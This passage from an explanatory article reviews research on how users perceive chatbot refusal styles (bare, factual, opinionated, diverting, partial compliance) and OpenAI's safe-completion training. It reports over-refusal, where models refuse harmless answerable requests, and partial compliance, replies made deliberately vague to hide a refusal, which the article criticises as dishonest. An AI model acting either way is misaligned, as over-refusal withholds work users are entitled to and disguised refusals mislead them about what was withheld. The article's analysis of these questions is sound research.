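# How users perceive different styles of chatbot refusals

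## What a chatbot refusal is, and what was known about its wording before 2024

A chatbot refusal is a reply in which a chatbot does not do what the user asked. Most chatbots now run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to write replies in ordinary language. They refuse mainly because they lack the ability or information to answer, or because their developer's rules forbid an answer they could give. A refusal can be curt or helpful, neutral or disapproving. Since 2024 researchers have run experiments to find out how much the wording matters to the people who read it.

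Refusals that deny a user the same thing can differ in how much they explain, what they offer instead and what they imply about the person who asked. Research on refusals calls these differences "style". For an experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) prepared a set of requests that includes the seemingly harmless "Can you share some classic jokes that stood the test of time". A chatbot could refuse this request by replying "I can't answer that." It could add a reason, for instance that many old jokes mock groups of people. It could decline and suggest something related, such as books on the history of comedy. It could tell the user that the request is inappropriate. Or it could write a few friendly sentences about why wordplay ages well, without including a joke or mentioning that it is refusing, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance.

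Whether the friendly chat about wordplay counts as a refusal depends on the definition. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) would count it, because it includes replies in which a model fails to carry out an instruction in full. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also goes by what a reply delivers, since a model sometimes says it will not help and then helps. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a model refuses when it fails, openly or not, to engage with a request in the way the context led the user to expect, so the same reply can be a refusal to one person and satisfy another. That definition suits interviews about people's experiences, but an experiment that fixes its replies in advance needs one that does not change with the reader.

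### "Cannot" and "should not"

A chatbot gives a technical refusal when it lacks the ability or information to answer, and a policy refusal when its developer's rules forbid the answer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) gives "I cannot access real-time legal databases" as an example of a technical refusal. Pasch calls refusals based on content rules, such as "That request is inappropriate", "ethical refusals".

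Von Recum and colleagues built a taxonomy of 16 categories on this division. The "should not" categories cover requests that would break the law, expose someone's private details, spread hazardous information or produce content unfit for the workplace, along with anything the business running the chatbot has prohibited in its instructions. The "cannot" categories cover requests that need a medium the system can't handle (such as a picture from a model that only writes text) or a skill it lacks, and questions that make no sense. Four more categories cover missing information: events after the training data ends, answers nobody knows, facts too obscure to appear in the data, and things the user left out, such as the program that needs fixing.

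Brahman and colleagues proposed a different taxonomy, also in 2024. According to Li and colleagues' summary, it covers unsafe requests and four other kinds that need not be dangerous: incomplete requests, unsupported ones (the system has no means of fulfilling them), indeterminate ones (no definite answer exists) and humanizing ones (they treat the system as a person). Most of these are clearly requests that a chatbot "cannot" fulfil. Humanizing requests are harder to classify. A chatbot asked about its childhood has none to describe, but it could easily make one up, and its developer may well have a rule against that.

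The boundary is unclear in other cases too. A request to a text-only model for a graphic picture belongs under both headings, and von Recum and colleagues abandoned mutually exclusive categories. When four people independently labelled the same 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more different categories. The researchers had picked the sample for its variety, so labellers would probably disagree less about everyday refusals. Some of the disagreement arose because many refusals gave no reason, and the labellers had to guess it from the request, as a user who reads "I can't answer that" also must.

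The reason a refusal gives, if any, may not be its real cause, so Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the justification in the text. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, the oldest from early 2024 and the newest from 2026, and 77% of the replies did not comply. Of those, 70% cited the harm or wrongness of the request, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's rules, and 1% cited inability. The low figure for inability is unsurprising because every request was harmful. All of these models work under their developers' policies, yet their policy refusals mostly read as moral judgements and rarely as the application of a rule.

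### How models learn to refuse, and why they overdo it

A model learns to refuse late in its training, during a stage called post-training. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model many requests paired with suitable replies and train it to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request, and developers train the model to produce replies more like those people preferred. Some of the replies in these training datasets are refusals, and von Recum and colleagues trace refusal behaviour to them. The leading developers keep most of these datasets private, so little is known about what they contain.

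Developers can train technical refusals in the same way. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer questions it is confident about and refuse those it is uncertain about. This is meant to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but factually wrong answers.

Both sorts of training can cause over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request that the system could have answered. Rates of over-refusal differ a great deal between families of models. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, had the lowest hallucination rate on the answers it attempted but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

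Policy refusals are difficult because a model has only the words of a request to go on, not the user's motive. Zheng and colleagues paired the request for classic jokes with two different users, a humorist collecting material for a light-hearted coffee-table book and someone who wants jokes to use against certain people. Both type the same sentence, so the model must serve both or refuse both, and if it refuses, the humorist reads the refusal too. A good share of refusals reach people who meant no harm. This is probably the best reason to care about wording, since few people would insist on a gentle reply for someone planning a crime.

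### Three theories of how users react

The later experiments take their predictions largely from three theories, all of them older than language models.

People tend to treat a machine that talks as a social partner, an idea Nass and Moon set out in 2000 as "computers are social actors". Pasch applies it to refusals: a user who asks for a joke and gets "That request is inappropriate" may feel talked down to, much as if a person had said it.

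In politeness theory, which Brown and Levinson published in 1987, everyone has a "face", a public self-image that they want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of what one wants, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A refusal threatens both, and its wording affects how much it threatens each. Telling someone that it is wrong to want old jokes threatens positive face. Steering the same person towards a history of comedy is kinder, but it still threatens negative face because it replaces their plan with someone else's.

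Li and colleagues add that the excuse determines who takes the blame. Citing inability puts the blame on the speaker, citing a rule puts it on an outside authority, and raising a moral objection puts it on the person who asked. Human speakers also soften refusals with apologies and hedges. Li and colleagues found no hedges in the chatbot replies they collected. For the two developers they followed over time, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from more than 90% for models from early 2024 to 0–4% by early 2026. They analysed only text, so their study does not show whether users miss the apologies.

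Expectation violation theory (Burgoon, 1993) holds that people's reactions to a breach of norms depend on how unexpected it is and on what it suggests about the other party's intentions. A user who asks about this morning's news will probably not mind learning that the model's knowledge stops last year, because people expect software to have limits. But if a user asks for old jokes and gets a warning about offensive content, the warning is unexpected and hints at distrust of the user.

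All three theories seem to favour technical refusals over policy refusals, but Pasch points out that one can argue the opposite. A policy refusal may come across as responsible caution and so raise trust, while a technical refusal may look like incompetence, especially when the user expected an easy answer. The theories do not establish which effect is larger, so Pasch stated both hypotheses and used the data to decide between them.

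### Experiments with robots and earlier chatbots

Before language models became common, experimenters had tested some aspects of refusal wording on robots and much simpler chatbots. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) drew on politeness theory. They expected the best refusal of an unethical command to threaten the hearer's face in proportion to how bad the command was.

Their 58 participants, recruited from a crowdworking site in the United States, watched videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. Depending on the video, the other then asks the robot for a hint on how to win or asks it to check whether the absent student's wallet has money in it. In the mild refusal, the robot asks whether the student is sure about the request. In the harsh refusal, it rebukes the student, for example by saying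 "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations of request and refusal and rated them on scales from 0 to 100, with 50 as the ideal level of harshness.

Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for a student who only wanted a hint. Jackson and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival, and the factor for this result was close to 89,000. This was also the only combination of request and reply that clearly made the robot less likeable than it had been at the start. Participants rated the opposite mismatch, a gentle question in reply to the request about the wallet, as not harsh enough, but the factor was less than 3 and the robot's likeability did not measurably fall. Jackson and colleagues took the results as support for matching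 the harshness of a refusal to the seriousness of the request, and advised erring on the mild side. Their evidence against scolding people over small things is very strong, but they have little evidence that serious requests call for stern refusals.

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) gathered existing chatbots' replies to verbal abuse and asked crowdworkers to rate how appropriate the replies were. Polite refusal consistently scored highly, while ratings of other strategies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse.

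*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studied technical failures, in which a chatbot does not understand the user. Such a chatbot matches each message to a task on a fixed list, and the conversation breaks down when no match is good enough. In one scenario, a bank customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a card. The researchers wrote eight possible responses. The chatbot could act on its best guess without comment, say that it had not understood and ask again, ask for confirmation, list some tasks it could do, or transfer the customer to a human. The other three responses explained the failure, for example by marking the words the chatbot did not know. The 203 participants compared a total of 1,624 pairs of scripted conversations and chose the chatbot they preferred in each pair.

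Participants preferred the list of options to each of the other seven. They liked that it saved typing and moved things along. Marking the unknown words ranked second because it showed people what to rephrase. Handing over to a human ranked last when the customer's next attempt succeeded, but second when that attempt also failed.

In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, acknowledging a breakdown was clearly better only when the chatbot also offered options or a usable explanation. Saying "I did not understand" and asking again did not do significantly better than acting on the wrong guess. These results support a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that users want a chatbot to acknowledge a breakdown. The scripts may also overstate the benefit of offering options, since a real chatbot's list may not include the right task. The sample leaned towards men with college degrees.

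It was unclear how far these findings applied to language models. The bank's chatbot has a short menu of options, which a customer who hits its limits can learn. A language model accepts almost any request, so its limits are harder to see and it is harder to offer a suitable alternative. The chatbot study also covered only failures of understanding, while the robot study covered only moral objections. Both of the robot's replies expressed disapproval, so the study could not compare them with a bare refusal or an offer of an alternative. Neither study compared several wordings of a language model's refusal for both technical and policy reasons. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) did so with four styles: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated.

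## The 2024 experiments: four styles of refusal compared

Wester and colleagues, of Aalborg University in Denmark and the University of Lübeck in Germany, presented their experiments in May 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They started from the observation that people ask language models for help with homework, lifestyle advice and hard decisions, and are often refused. In two studies, they asked how participants perceived the four styles of refusal, which they call "denials". One study covered refusals due to a model's technical limitations, and the other covered refusals due to "social policy restrictions".

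A baseline denial is brief and gives no reason. A factual denial gives a factual reason, such as a limit on what the system can do. An opinionated denial tells the user that the request is inappropriate. A diverting denial steers the user towards something else.

*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the last three styles for a study of creative writers. In one example, a writer pasted in two paragraphs of fiction and asked for three outlines that would join them into one story. The chatbot's reply opened with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", which on its own would be a baseline denial. In the factual part, the chatbot said that an AI lacks the human experience needed for a meaningful story. In the opinionated part, it called asking an AI for complex outlines "inappropriate" because this "diminishes the creative process". In the diverting part, it suggested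 three other activities, including a visit to a new café or park. Qin and colleagues wrote their prompts for harmless requests that the model could easily have fulfilled, so the wording is less typical of everyday refusals than the styles themselves are.

### Why the bare refusal did worst

Participants in the 2024 experiments rated the baseline denial as significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They "generally appreciated" the diverting denial. The finding against the baseline denial is firmer because it rests on statistically significant differences on all four measures. General appreciation is a looser claim, and it does not show that people like a diverting denial much more than a factual one.

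Frustration and appropriateness are also more informative measures than usefulness and relevance. "I can't assist with that" contains nothing that could help with the user's problem, so it scores low on usefulness and relevance almost by definition, whereas a short reply could in principle do well on the other two. Zheng and colleagues, who used the same frustration measure in their own experiment, describe it as covering feelings of being blocked, disappointed or annoyed. The most interesting result of the study is that users found the baseline denial more frustrating than the other styles, since they might well have felt equally blocked by all four, none of which delivers what they asked for.

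The cause of the frustration is harder to identify. The baseline denial is shorter than the other styles, gives no reason, and offers no way forward. Participants who disliked it may have found it curt, wanted to know the reason, or wanted help. If curtness is the problem, a friendlier sentence would fix it. If people want the reason, the chatbot needs access to it and permission to disclose it. If they want help, rewording the refusal won't be enough, and the chatbot has to offer something useful.

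An experiment could separate these explanations by varying length, courtesy and the presence of a reason independently. "I can't see live court records" is about as short as "I can't help with that", but it gives a reason, and a long, courteous refusal could give none. The four styles tested in 2024 combine these features, so comparing them shows which combination people prefer but not which feature they are responding to. The earlier experiment with a bank's chatbot gives some reason to suspect that substance matters more than courtesy, because customers there liked a list of options best and a plain admission of failure helped little.

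Wester and colleagues report their main results for both studies together. Even with separate results, this design would make it difficult to compare technical and policy refusals directly. The requests that exceed a model's abilities are mostly different from those its developer forbids, and a person may care more about one request than another regardless of why it was refused.

### Reasons and reproaches

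Factual and opinionated denials both give the user a reason, but opinionated denials criticize the request, so politeness theory predicts that people will react worse to them. Li and colleagues contrast brief denials with "informative or redirective" ones in their summary of the 2024 results. This favours the factual style, but they do not say which group the opinionated style belongs to.

Qin and colleagues' study helps explain why reactions to an opinionated refusal might vary. In mid-2025 they recruited 22 creative writers aged 20 to 33, most of whom had already used a language model for their writing. Each writer brought work in progress and three typical requests, such as for an outline, a continuation or a grammar check. The writers first gave these requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in the ordinary way. The researchers then instructed the model to refuse, and each writer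 read at least 18 refusals. Some were in a standard tone, and others were humorous, romantic, inspirational or critical. In one version the chatbot asked about the writer's motivation before refusing.

Writers who thought of the chatbot as a tool preferred the factual explanation, which they called "objective" or "humbler", and some heard the opinionated explanation as "scolding". Writers who wanted something closer to a collaborator sometimes found the opinionated explanation "caring". They accepted remarks about the craft of writing but found remarks about themselves too personal. In the critical tone, for example, the chatbot accused the writer with the two paragraphs of "narrative laziness". A few writers liked even the personal criticism because it made them want to prove the chatbot wrong.

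An opinionated refusal can judge a practice, a particular request or the person who made it, and a reader may accept one of these judgements and resent another. This fits the 2019 robot experiment, in which people objected strongly to a rebuke over a trivial matter. An average rating for the opinionated style would hide such differences and depend a good deal on which judgements the experimenters wrote.

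Qin and colleagues' study cannot rank the styles, because every refusal in it combined a factual explanation, an opinionated explanation and a list of alternatives. The factual explanation was that the model could not fulfil the requests as a human would, but the writers had just watched it carry them out. A true statement of inability might have been more convincing. A warning that AI will stunt a writer's creativity is also a much milder reproach than a suggestion that a user is planning to hurt somebody.

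Factual and opinionated reasons are harder to tell apart in policy refusals. A chatbot that cannot search court records can say so without judging anyone. But if it refuses because a request is harmful, the reason is itself a judgement on the request, and most of the policy refusals collected by Li and colleagues gave this reason. The neutral alternative is to cite the developer's rule, but that works only if the rule is public and reasonably stable.

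Rules of this kind can change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing material related to Israel substantially more often, but OpenAI announced no change of policy. Users who were refused could hardly have received an accurate factual denial unless OpenAI was willing to say what had changed.

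Dai and colleagues cite the 2024 experiments, among other work, to support the view that users generally prefer explanations and alternatives to baseline denials. This seems right about people's preferences, but it is easier for developers to act on in technical refusals than in policy refusals, where an honest explanation may be awkward to give.

### Offering something else

Wester and colleagues also recommended ways to design refusals that are closer to what people expect. Their results strongly support avoiding bare refusals, and give reasonable support to steering the user to something else where possible. How well steering works must depend on what the chatbot has to offer, and the writers in Qin and colleagues' study were quite specific about this.

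Participants agreed more about the structure of a refusal than about its tone. They wanted both an explanation and alternatives, and they wanted to be told what each alternative would do for them. They valued suggestions they had not thought of themselves, and some asked for step-by-step guidance. The alternatives in this study were all activities away from the chatbot, such as reading a short story or keeping a journal. In an ordinary product, a diverting denial would more often offer something the chatbot itself can supply, such as material on a related, safer topic.

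The kind of task mattered too. Writers were more willing to accept a refusal and consider the alternatives when they had asked for new ideas. When they wanted a fact looked up or their grammar corrected, they expected the chatbot to comply. This makes sense because the search for ideas is open-ended, and a walk in the park may help as much as a chatbot's list would, but a walk doesn't help with correcting grammar.

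Reactions could also depend on timing. One writer thought that a refusal at the start of a project, when ideas are still unclear, might lead people to give up. Another said that a refusal would spoil the enjoyment when they already knew what they wanted to do. So the same suggestion can be welcome at one point in a task and irritating at another. A chatbot that has only the text of a request often can't tell which point the user has reached.

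Some writers found a question about their motivation gentler than an immediate refusal, and it helped them think about why they were using AI. Others disliked it because they could not put a motivation into words. In the researchers' setup, the chatbot refused whatever the writer answered, which would probably also become tiresome with repetition.

### Ratings, behaviour and the missing answer

The 2024 experiments measured perceptions, and it is unclear how these translate into behaviour. A person frustrated by a refusal may rephrase the request, switch to another chatbot, look elsewhere or drop the matter. When a chatbot refuses for safety reasons, its developer would presumably like the user to drop the matter, and a pleasant refusal might or might not make that more likely. Qin and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring behaviour, since they counted a refusal as accepted when a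 writer was willing to reconsider the use of AI and did not just want to ignore or get around the refusal. One writer, who had planned to edit whatever the chatbot produced, decided after a refusal to look for more material first, but this was still only an intention stated in front of a researcher.

Qin and colleagues used refusals on purpose to interrupt people's work and make them think, and some writers saw value in the interruption. This suggests that a refusal can annoy someone and still do them some good, which a frustration rating alone would miss. The finding should not count for much in ordinary use, because most people who ask a chatbot for help have not agreed to be interrupted.

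A more serious limitation is that Wester and colleagues compared refusals only with other refusals. Participants favored the diverting denial over the other three styles, but they might still have strongly preferred an answer, and might have rated even a mediocre attempt at the task far above the best refusal. The experiments also did not vary the motive behind a request, so they cannot show whether people with innocent purposes take refusals harder than others do. A year later, Zheng and colleagues addressed both points by retesting three of the four styles, omitting the opinionated one, and adding replies that helped the user in part or in full.

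## 2025: refusals compared with real answers and with partial help

In January 2025 Pasch compared refusals with answers using records from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read replies from two language models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch kept only conversations that ended after a single request, which left 49,938 comparisons.

To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used most of them to train a classifier to sort replies into five categories: normal replies, policy refusals, technical refusals, and two kinds of "disclaimer", in which a model mentions an ethical or technical limit but attempts the task anyway. The classifier chose the right category for 88% of the labelled replies held back for testing. A reply that declined and then offered an alternative counted as a refusal, so Pasch's refusals include several of the styles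 that the 2024 experiments kept separate.

A reply type's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins outright. Nearly a third of comparisons end in a tie, so the average win rate is about a third rather than half. Normal replies won 36%, lost 33% and tied the rest. Technical refusals won 16% and lost 46%. Policy refusals won 8% and lost 51%.

A tie can mean that the visitor liked both replies or neither, and it is the natural choice when both models refuse. Comparing a refusal with a normal reply is a clearer test. In those comparisons, technical refusals won 13% of the time and policy refusals won 4%.

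These figures support the hypothesis that people mind policy refusals more than technical ones, but they don't show that people mind because they feel judged. Another possible reason is that Chatbot Arena visitors compare two replies. If someone asks for today's gold price, and one model responds that it has no live data while the other makes up a figure, the first reply is better and some visitors will know that. After a policy refusal, the other model's answer usually shows that a chatbot could have done what the visitor asked. People elsewhere usually see only one reply, so Chatbot Arena probably makes refusals look worse than they otherwise would.

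### Length, relevance and topic

Policy refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate about 9 percentage points higher. Pasch suggests that a longer refusal shows effort and has room for reasons or alternatives. However, the same increase in length went with a win rate about 8 points higher across all the replies in the data, most of which were not refusals, so visitors seem to have liked long replies in general. Length made no significant difference for technical refusals.

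Pasch also measured how close each reply was in meaning to the request. A refusal that mentions the topic scores higher on this measure than a stock apology. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with a win rate 1.6 percentage points higher for policy refusals and 2.5 points higher for technical ones. Both effects are small, though 1.6 points is not trivial for policy refusals, which win only 8% of the time.

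Visitors' reactions to policy refusals also depended on the topic of the request. Pasch ran the requests through OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter for harmful content. It did not flag 70% of those that had drawn a policy refusal, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Policy refusals won 7% and lost 55% of the comparisons on these unflagged requests, compared with 11% and 43% on flagged requests. They won 15% when the request concerned illegal activity but only 5% when it involved sex or violence, so visitors did not reliably accept refusals of flagged requests.

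None of this isolates style, because the models generated their own wording. A model might give long explanations when refusing borderline requests and curt refusals to crude ones, so a difference that seems to come from the wording could come from the request. Pasch's statistical analysis adjusts for which models wrote the two replies, but the comparison of long and short refusals does not adjust for what the visitor asked. Longer refusals also tend to contain more substance, which may explain an apparent effect of length. To separate these influences, an experimenter has to hold the request fixed and vary the reply.

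### One question, five replies

Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants in the United States each rate eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each request came with a benign or malicious motive for the participant to adopt. One of the 20 requests was "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?" In the benign version, the participant is preparing for a camping trip, while in the malicious version, they are planning a crime in a remote area and may need to burn the evidence.

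GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance, following definitions of five strategies. For the question about fire, the definitions would produce something like this:

- **Direct refusal**, the baseline denial of the 2024 study: "I can't help with that."
- **Explanation-based refusal**, adapted from the factual denial: the chatbot declines because advice on starting fires could lead to injury or damage.
- **Redirection**, adapted from the diverting denial: the chatbot declines but suggests some guides to campsite safety.
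- **Partial compliance**: the chatbot remarks that a fire needs heat, air and dry fuel and that damp weather makes it harder, but never explains how to get a spark.
- **Full compliance**: the chatbot explains step by step how to use a flint and steel.

Every participant received four full answers and one reply of every other kind. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the effects that Zheng and colleagues report.

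| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Direct refusal did worst on every measure, as it had in 2024. Zheng and colleagues judge explanation slightly better than redirection, but the two scored about the same on satisfaction and frustration. Participants found redirection a little more helpful, and explanation more appropriate and clearly more transparent. This qualifies the 2024 finding that people generally appreciate diverting denials. Participants preferred redirection to a bare refusal, but a plain reason worked about as well. The result may depend on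 the alternatives GPT-4o chose for the redirections.

The wording of a refusal affects satisfaction less than whether users get some of what they asked for. The three open refusals differ by less than 0.8 points on satisfaction, and all fall well below the midpoint of the scale. Partial compliance scores 1.3 points above the best of them. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowers satisfaction by 1.4 points, while a direct refusal lowers it by 3.5. On all the other measures too, the negative effect of partial compliance is less than half that of a direct refusal.

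Participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive, but the requests themselves were neutral, and the researchers screened every reply for harmful content. In one malicious scenario, a person who wants to give a speech against vaccines asks how vaccines work, and an accurate answer does little damage. We can't tell from this result how people would react to a chatbot that gave real help with a serious crime.

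### How much the motive matters

Zheng and colleagues conclude that motive has "negligible impact" on how people perceive a reply. In their main regression, which estimates the contributions of several factors at once, motive explains almost none of the variation in satisfaction. But the regression also includes participants' ratings of how far the chatbot should have complied and how well the reply matched their expectations. Someone playing a criminal may well expect less help than someone playing a camper. If so, those ratings absorb part of the effect of motive.

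Zheng and colleagues infer from a second analysis, which considers motive and type of reply together, that people with malicious motives react "more negatively" to a refusal than people with benign ones. Their numbers show the opposite for satisfaction with open refusals. The analysis has separate terms for the motive, the reply, their combination, and whether the reply suited the motive. The last term is redundant, because a full answer always counted as suiting a benign motive and a refusal as suiting a malicious one. The terms therefore have no unique values and can't be interpreted individually. Their sums are still meaningful, because they give the average rating for each pairing of motive and reply.

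Benign users were less satisfied than malicious ones with all three kinds of refusal. Compared with benign users who got a full answer, satisfaction with a direct refusal was 3.9 points lower for benign users and 3.3 lower for malicious ones. The drops were 3.2 and 2.5 for explanation-based refusals, and 3.0 and 2.8 for redirection. The difference between the two groups was larger for ethical appropriateness, where participants rated a direct refusal about 3 points lower when the motive was benign and about 2 points lower when it was malicious.

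For a direct refusal, the user's motive affects satisfaction nearly as much as adding an explanation does. Zheng and colleagues are still right that the type of reply matters much more. With partial compliance, satisfaction drops by 1.6 points whatever the motive, which is useful for a chatbot that can't tell whether a user means harm.

Two features of the design make the results somewhat less certain. Participants who saw benign requests refused also saw malicious ones answered in full, which may have made the refusals seem especially unfair. The malicious users were volunteers playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how well they stayed in it.

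### What models do and what training rewards

Zheng and colleagues also tested which strategies nine language models used. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and several open models. The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. These results describe an earlier generation of chatbots. OpenAI removed its three models from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

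One possible cause is reward models, which score replies during training so that a language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five kinds of reply. Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four refusal strategies, and several scorers ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. The scorers disagreed considerably, and two of them ranked full compliance first for requests that looked harmful, whatever the motive.

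Zheng and colleagues see this as a conflict between training and what users want. They may be right, but a low score for partial compliance is not obviously a mistake. A deliberately vague reply to a harmless question is a poor answer, and a good scorer should mark it down.

### The honesty objection

Partial compliance is designed to hide that it is a refusal. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make these replies "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". A camper who reads that dry fuel is important can't tell that the chatbot could have explained how to use a flint and steel. The camper may conclude that the chatbot knows little about fires, or that there is little to know, and so has no reason to mention the camping trip and ask again. A blunt "I can't help with that" is more useful in this one respect, because people at least know to look elsewhere.

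The study's most worrying result is that participants rated the chatbot as slightly more transparent about what it chose to disclose when it partially complied than when it refused and openly gave its reasons. Participants who didn't notice that a reply was concealing something had no reason to rate it lower for that. They also didn't have to use the advice to light a fire, so they never found out that it was useless. Ratings taken immediately after reading probably show partial compliance at its best.

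There are some arguments for giving partial help without openly refusing. Zheng and colleagues point to research on politeness, which finds that people use vague replies to avoid straining a relationship. Many users may also want only general information, and a malicious user who never meets an open refusal gets no cue to try a different wording. This last point is a real argument for concealing the refusal, although doing so sacrifices the interests of everyone else who asks the same question. The politeness argument is weaker than it looks, because vagueness between people usually works when the listener takes the hint, and a chatbot's user may not realize there is one.

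A chatbot could also give the general information and say that it is leaving out the details. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this reply, so their results can't show whether participants liked the information or the absence of a refusal. The nearest evidence comes from Pasch, who found that ethical disclaimers won 27% of their contests against normal replies, compared with 4% for policy refusals. A reply that is open about an ethical concern can evidently still win. But some of these disclaimers withhold very little. In Pasch's example, a model says that it does not encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formulas. Openly partial help withholds more, so it would probably do somewhat worse than 27%.

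### How developers tell models to decline

By August 2025 OpenAI had changed how it trained its models to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of a request, and small changes in wording could change which they did. The paper gives the example of a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. An older model, o3, fully answered a neutrally worded version. When the same request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 wrote only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

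Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, one scorer rates each reply for safety and another rates it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two:

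reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.1. Adding a good reason and a useful alternative might raise both its helpfulness score and its reward to 0.5. These scores are invented, but they show why the formula discourages the bare refusals that users dislike most.

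The helpfulness score gives credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", and GPT-5's reply to the firework request is open about what it withholds. It says it can't give detailed instructions because they could enable harm. It then redirects the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. As partial help, it offers to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

However, the method doesn't guarantee such openness. Under Yuan and colleagues' definition, a safe-completion must stay general and within the safety rules, but it doesn't have to mention that anything is missing. A smooth, vague answer could also score highly for helpfulness. If the scorer rates answers as Zheng and colleagues' participants did, training could even favour the vague answer over an honest refusal.

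Motive still matters under OpenAI's policy. When a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should decline courteously, even if it would give the same general information to anyone else. This fits the ratings of ethical appropriateness, in which direct refusals scored higher when the motive was malicious.

Other researchers have tried to improve refusals without replacing them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. This avoids the honesty problem but, judging by Zheng and colleagues' figures, may satisfy users less than partial answers do.

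OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. In September 2025 it changed the refusal style there to safe completion, which it expected to make replies near safety boundaries "more helpful and transparent". In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and reports that the update drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

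Being truthful about what a model does seems to include telling users when it is holding something back. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz contrasts its principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A commitment to honesty, whether as a rule or a virtue, counts against replies designed to pass for full answers, even if users rate them highly.

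## 2026: repeated refusals and refusals in mental health conversations

The 2025 studies mostly compared refusals with usable answers. But a chatbot that doesn't know something will often hallucinate if it doesn't refuse. A user may also get several refusals in one sitting. In September 2026, Nahar and colleagues published an experiment that covers both situations.

The study's 599 participants, all in the United States, each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. They clicked a button to get what looked like a live reply, but GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers months before. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants an example question, which was whether American lawyers can lie for their clients. The correct answer was no, while the hallucinated answer was that lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

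One group saw nine correct answers, nine hallucinations and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals among their 18 replies, and two more saw four, with the other replies again split equally between correct answers and hallucinations. In each pair, one group read only "I'm unable to answer that question", while the other also read a reason, either that the chatbot had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. All the refusals were technical, so the results do not directly apply to policy refusals.

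Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Nahar and colleagues report the overall averages for the first and third groups in the table, and the other three can be calculated from the number of replies of each kind.

| Group | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Refusals | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
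| Two refusals with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
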